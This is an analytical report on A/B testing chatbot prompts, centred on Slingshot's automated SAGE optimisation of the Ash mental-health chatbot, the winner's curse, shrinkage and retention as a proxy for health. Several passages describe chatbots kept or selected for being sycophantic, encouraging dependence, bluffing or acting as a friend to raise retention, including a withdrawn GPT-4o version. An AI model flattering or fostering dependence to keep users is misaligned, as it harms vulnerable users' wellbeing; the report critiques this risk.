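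From 7 April to 8 May 2026, QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace, tested a language model that reorders search results. In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search*, Ntimane, Cunha and colleagues (2026) report 5.3% more clicks and 4.8% more scheduled visits. The increase in clicks lasted throughout the test, so a brief novelty effect is unlikely to explain it. But a month may be too short to show whether more people found a home.

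Ash's tests are long enough to measure next-day return but cover only two days of the week. *SAGE* (2026) defends using next-day return because the app records it automatically and people must come back before the chatbot can help them. It also cites an association between use and improvement in depression, but concedes that lasting effects on mental health take too long to test for each change. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) measured outcomes such as sleep and life satisfaction after four weeks, as long as 14 of Ash's tests. Kirk and colleagues found that people's attachment to a chatbot grew without any improvement in their health, which is a reason for caution. Their chatbot wasn't designed for therapy, though, so Ash may do better.

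### Minimum durations by type of change

The minimums below are inferred from this evidence and are not an established standard. They account for the weekly cycle and the time an outcome takes to occur, but not for sample size, so a test must run longer if it needs more users. They apply to launch decisions, and the company can still stop a test early for harm.

| Change | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
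| Wording that leaves tone and answer length alone | 1 full week | Most outcomes appear within days |
| Model | 2 full weeks | Users adapt, and less common tasks need time to come up |
| Tool access | 2 full weeks, or longer if errors surface later | A wrong edit or payment may go unnoticed at first |
| Tone or personality | 4 weeks for each user | Appeal can fade while attachment grows |
| Memory | 4 weeks for each user | The system must first store something and then use it |

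The company should classify a change by what it could affect, not by how small the edit is. Anthropic's length limit took only two sentences to write, but it affected the quality of code. A new model usually has a new tone, so a new model that people turn to for personal advice needs a four-week test. But most people contact a boiler company's chatbot only once, so a test of its tone can end after a week or two.

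The minimum test length for memory changes is the least certain. Kirk and colleagues found few effects of memory after four weeks. There may be few to find, or they may take longer to appear. The evidence on tool access is also thin. InfoQ quotes a user who warns that in automated work, a drop in quality goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

A four-week test can fit between model updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. The test needs only about 400 people per group who complete the surveys to detect a difference in social satisfaction like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. If the company can't wait four weeks, it could launch after two and keep a holdback until every outcome has had time to appear. That is reasonable only if a rollback would undo the likely harm.

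It is unclear whether any official or industry standard sets a minimum test length. The EU's AI Act sets a maximum of six months. Companies can set their own limits. In Kuaishou's *AgentX*, an agent reads the minimum and maximum number of days from the platform's settings and doesn't recommend a launch decision until the minimum has passed.

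## What happens when tests are run one after another

A company that tests prompts all year makes the winner of each test the control for the next. If it adds up the measured gains to estimate the total effect of its launches, the estimate will be too high, because each version won partly by luck.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the support company tests three new prompts against the old one, and each measured gain has a standard error of one point. The figures are invented.

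| Prompt | True gain, in points | Measured gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The company launches B and reports a gain of 1.7 points, though B's true gain is 0.5. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, and it happens on average as well as in unlucky cases. If all three prompts had a true gain of one point, the highest of the three measurements would average about 1.6.

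*Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the size of the error in three ways, and two of them give clearly different results in this example. B's measured gain differs by 1.2 points from B's own true gain and by 0.7 points from the true gain of the best prompt, A. A company adding up the gains from its launches needs the 1.2-point figure, because it launched B.

Launching only changes with significant results doesn't remove the winner's curse. With 80% power, significant results overstate a true gain by about 13% on average. With 20% power, they more than double it on average, because a result must be at least 1.75 times the true gain to be significant. *MUSE* (2025) cites Lee and Shen (2018) on the same problem in large testing programmes, where totals that include only the significant experiments are too high.

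### Shrinkage

The usual correction is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of similar tests. If a test measures a gain $y$ with standard error $s$, and the true gains in similar tests have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\mu+b\,(y-\mu),\qquad b=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The factor $b$ is close to 1 for a precise test, which keeps nearly all of its measured gain, and close to 0 for a noisy one. The multilevel model for user groups, described earlier, uses the same formula.

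Suppose the company's past prompts added 0.2 points on average, and their true gains had a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $b=0.25/1.25=0.2$, and B's estimate falls from 1.7 to $0.2+0.2\times1.5=0.5$ points, which happens to be exactly right. A's estimate falls to 0.24, which is much too low. Shrinkage is right on average over many tests, but it can be badly wrong about one of them, especially a rare change with a large effect.

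If the assumed mean and spread are correct, the corrected estimate stays unbiased even when the analyst picked the test because its result was large. But when all the tests are equally precise, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the company would still launch B but claim a smaller effect.

### Eight cycles on Ash

Slingshot AI, the company behind the mental-health chatbot Ash, let an AI system improve the chatbot's prompt over eight successive tests. The system and the paper about it are both called *SAGE*. One agent runs code on the previous cycle's conversations to find recurring problems, a second group of agents investigates one suspected problem each, and a third group writes new prompts to fix the confirmed problems. A run takes about an hour and costs $66 on average. Clinical experts reviewed every proposed prompt before users saw it. They admitted one to three per cycle and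 edited none.

Slingshot then randomly assigned users to the current prompt or a candidate for about 48 hours. It excluded any candidate that did worse on safety or sycophancy, and promoted whichever of the rest most increased the share of users who came back the next day. If no candidate beat the current prompt, Slingshot kept it, as in cycle 3.

An automated check of the chatbot's messages provided the two gates, one for safety violations and one for sycophancy. Safety violations included unsafe handling of suicide plans, unrequested diagnoses and false claims to credentials. Each promoted prompt produced violations in at most 0.04% of messages and sycophancy in 1.6% to 2.7%. In cycle 4, Slingshot rejected a prompt for shorter replies because 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the control, even though its retention was acceptable.

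That veto blocked the prompt, but only after real users had talked to it, as its retention result shows. The gates also compare each candidate with the current prompt, so they are guardrails rather than safety floors. Small permitted losses could therefore have accumulated from cycle to cycle, though neither rate rose steadily over these eight cycles.

The table shows the promoted prompts. All gains are relative, so a rise from 30% to 33% of users would count as 10%.

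| Cycle | Main change | Measured gain | Standard error | Probability of beating the control | Gain after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First SAGE prompt | 5.91% | 5.00 | 0.88 | 1.63% |
| 2 | Slower pace in first session | 2.45% | 2.74 | 0.82 | 1.48% |
| 3 | None | – | – | – | 0% |
| 4 | Pacing, and a ban on jargon | 1.52% | 4.46 | 0.63 | 1.10% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | 5.12% | 2.43 | 0.98 | 2.56% |
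| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | 1.77% | 2.42 | 0.77 | 1.30% |
| 7 | More variety between turns | 3.09% | 2.16 | 0.92 | 1.91% |
| 8 | Active identity construction | 6.53% | 3.07 | 0.98 | 2.53% |

Only cycles 5 and 8 passed Slingshot's 95% threshold. Their two-sided p-values are between 0.03 and 0.04, and a Bonferroni correction for all 19 candidates would require a p-value below 0.0026. *SAGE* gives standard errors but no user counts. Assuming 30% of users came back the next day, the standard errors correspond to about 1,900 users per version in cycle 1 and 10,000 in cycle 7.

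The measured gains compound to 29.4%. To correct this figure, Slingshot estimated $\mu$ and $\tau$ from all 19 candidates, including the losers, and got an average gain of 1.02% with a standard deviation of 1.88. The typical standard error was 3.05, so most of the variation between results was noise. In cycle 8, for example, $b$ is 0.27 and the estimate falls to about $1.02+0.27\times(6.53-1.02)=2.5\%$. The corrected gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

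The corrected figure is much more believable, but it relies heavily on the 1.02% average. Seven launches that each added 1.02% would give 7.4%, more than half of the total. That average comes from nineteen noisy results and has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the true average could be zero. The published interval treats the average as known. Allowing for its uncertainty widens the interval to about 1% to 27%, and it should probably be wider still because candidates in the same cycle shared a control group.

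*SAGE* also reports a simulation of the selection process, which gives 11.1%. The simulation uses the same average and spread, so it would share any error in them. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but other parts of the app were also changing, so the paper rightly doesn't count this as confirmation. The gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The probabilities in the table imply that about one of the seven promoted prompts was worse than the one it replaced.

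### Retention as a stand-in for clinical benefit

Even if the gain in next-day return were certain, it would matter only if it made people healthier or was correlated with something that did. Slingshot defends the metric with three arguments, some stronger than others.

Slingshot says, correctly, that clinical questionnaires burden users and that the people who keep filling them in are not typical. The standard depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks about the past two weeks, so it couldn't show much in a 48-hour test. But the company also has a model that estimates the score from a user's first week of conversations, described in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026). For 422 users kept out of the training data, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with questionnaire scores and an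 average error of four points on a 27-point scale.

That is too inaccurate for tracking one person, since a five-point change counts as clinically meaningful, but the errors partly cancel in an average over thousands of people. The greater danger is that a new prompt changes how people talk. Ash's final prompt tells the chatbot to stay with practical problems unless the user raises feelings. Users may then mention sadness less often, which would lower their estimated depression even if they felt no better. Slingshot would have to compare the estimates with questionnaires in each arm, and Tieleman and colleagues say the model still needs validation against changes within a person. Health is therefore hard to measure in each two-day cycle, but longer tests should still include it.

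The second part of the defence is that people who use Ash more improve more. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) found that estimated depression fell by 0.54 standard deviations among the heaviest users and 0.13 among those who dropped out early. The study had no control group, and the causation could run the other way, since people who feel better have a reason to keep using Ash. Wolfe and colleagues also caution against using the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement.

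The association is also small. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, the number of active days explained about 1% of the variation in outcomes that remained after adjusting for people's starting scores. Each additional active day was associated with 0.027 points more life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale. If this association were entirely causal, and the 13.2% gain in next-day return raised active days in proportion, from about 18 to 20 in four weeks, life satisfaction would rise by about 0.06 points.

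For many users the association may be reversed. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 Ash users and classed 48% as non-responders. Each extra active day in a two-week period was associated with a PHQ-9 change that was 0.22 points worse among non-responders and 0.14 points better among the largest group of improvers. The study grouped people by how their symptoms developed, so this can't show that Ash harmed anyone. People may use it more when they feel worse, in which case high use is partly a sign of distress.

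Studies of other chatbots also find links in the opposite direction. MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* reports that people who used AI more often had stronger symptoms of depression, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. These are also associations, so they don't settle the question either.

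Finally, Slingshot argues that adoption is the main constraint for now, because people have to return before the app can help them or anyone can measure its long-term effects. The argument is most convincing about helping users, since 52% of those in the engagement study dropped out early. It is less convincing about measurement, because an app with 100,000 users already has enough people for a clinical comparison if a small share answer surveys. Next-day return also counts as a failure someone who got what they needed and left. The argument should no longer apply once enough people return, but *SAGE* doesn't say how many would be enough.

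The evidence against retention is stronger in one respect, because it comes from randomised experiments. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the more engaging, relationship-seeking chatbots no more helpful than the others. Appeal and attachment were highest at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, so a retention test might pick a subtly clingy chatbot over an obviously clingy one.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, even though it benefited them less.

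None of this shows that Ash makes people dependent. One of the two changes that passed Slingshot's threshold told the chatbot to put honesty before agreeableness, and the final prompt tells it to drop a subject when the user asks. After four weeks, Ash's users left home more often and were happier with their relationships, although that study had no control group and included only people who stayed. But neither of Slingshot's gates measures dependence, and every study of Ash described here has authors from the company. Next-day return is a reasonable way to choose between similar wordings, but it is poor evidence that eight rounds of choosing have improved anyone's health.

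### Selection without training

The procedure optimised the Ash chatbot for retention, even though nobody trained its underlying model for that during the tests. Only changes that bring more people back are kept. This resembles evolution, and also reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a change that raises the metric and zero for any other.

The test can't show why users return. A chatbot may keep users by solving their problems, or by agreeing with them, ending every answer with a suggested next question, bluffing when it doesn't know the answer, or encouraging them to treat it as a friend. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew had also done well with users in its A/B test.

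Suppose prompts vary equally in usefulness and in how much they encourage dependence, these traits are unrelated, and both raise retention by the same amount. Choosing the prompt with the highest retention out of three then raises both traits by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, although the company wanted only more usefulness. With measurements as noisy as Ash's, both would rise by about half as much.

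However, a launch decision supplies only about one bit of information, yes or no, for each proposed change. That is tiny compared with what a model receives in training, so A/B testing has probably not had a major influence on how models behave so far.

Automated prompt search weakens that concession, mostly through the information it gets from conversations. Its agents look for behaviours in thousands of chats and measure how strongly each one is associated with the outcome the company wants. The candidates are therefore aimed at retention before any test begins, whereas the evolutionary argument assumed random changes. The launch decisions supply far less information. Each is a choice between the current prompt and at most three candidates, which supplies at most two bits of information, so Ash's eight cycles supplied at most 16, and noise reduced the useful amount further.

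Automation also makes frequent testing cheap. At $66 a run and one cycle every two days, a year of proposals would cost about $12,000. Traffic and clinical review would still limit the pace, and *SAGE* acknowledges that the system mainly refines behaviour already present in the data, so people have to supply any really new direction. The earlier concession still holds for a developer who occasionally tries a change by hand, but it is much less reassuring when a system studies users' behaviour and proposes improvements all year.

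### Testing the winner again

The most direct way to correct for the winner's curse is to test the winner again on new users. The second result is unbiased if the company reports it whatever it is, because nobody selected it for being high.

The number of users needed depends on which gain the company wants to confirm. If 30% of users return the next day, confirming a single 2% gain takes about 93,000 users per arm, far more than Ash seems to have had in any cycle. Confirming the whole 13.2% gain by comparing the final prompt with the original takes only about 2,100 per arm. A cautious company would plan to detect half of that gain, which takes about 8,600 per arm, or one more test roughly the size of Ash's larger cycles. That test would measure the combined effect of the changes directly instead of relying on a chain of assumptions, though it wouldn't show which changes had helped.

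Running tests one after another also takes longer, because each cycle has to wait for the previous one. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes how to separate the effects of tests that run on the same users at the same time, which avoids the delay when the tests change different parts of a product. A conversation can't use two complete system prompts at once, so a company like Slingshot would have to divide its users between the tests, and each test would take longer.

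### Keeping a group on the old version

A holdback can also keep the same random group on the original version through a whole series of launches. This measures the launches' combined effect, including slow effects that two-day tests miss. Slingshot kept no such group because its policy forbids leaving users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse. That belief deserves some doubt, because the prompt promoted in cycle 4 had only a 63% chance of being better. The policy is right if the old prompt fails a safety floor. Otherwise, a holdback with a fixed end date seems justified, because without a holdback nobody learns whether months of changes have helped.

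A 5% holdback could detect the 13.2% gain in next-day return with only about 1,100 people on the old prompt and 21,000 on the new one. Health outcomes are much harder to test. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in life satisfaction takes about 1,600 completed surveys per group, even with groups of equal size. In the first half of 2026, 1,284 new Ash users met the requirements of the four-week study. At that rate the comparison would take 15 months, or about 11 if the analysis adjusted for starting scores.

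The company must also survey people who have stopped using the app. If the new prompt leads more struggling people to keep using it, the remaining users may look less healthy even though the prompt harmed nobody. Engineers also have to maintain the old version and apply every urgent safety fix to both groups.

### Limiting false discoveries in a stream of tests

Instead of repeating tests, a company can set a stricter threshold for each one, using the online methods mentioned earlier for tests that arrive one at a time. One of them, called LOND, sets the threshold for test $t$ at

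$$\alpha_t=0.05\,\gamma_t\,(D_{t-1}+1)$$

The weights $\gamma_t$ are fixed in advance and add up to 1, and $D_{t-1}$ is the number of significant results so far. Each significant result loosens the later thresholds, because the false discovery rate allows a few false positives among many real effects. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate stays at or below 5%.

With eight planned tests and equal weights, the threshold starts at 0.00625, and each test needs 63% more users to keep 80% power. In an endless series, the weights have to shrink towards zero. If they are inversely proportional to the square of the test's number, a company without a discovery in its first 99 tests would need a p-value below about 0.000003 in the hundredth test.

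Under the eight-test version, none of Ash's candidates would have passed, so its users would still have the original prompt. If the 13.2% gain is real and useful, that is a lot to give up to avoid about one bad promotion. For small wording changes that meet every safety floor, it is reasonable to launch the version more likely to be better and confirm the accumulated gain later. The stricter thresholds suit a new model, a new personality or a public claim, where a mistake would do more harm. They only limit errors about the metric being tested, so a prompt that raises retention by making people dependent would still count as a true discovery.
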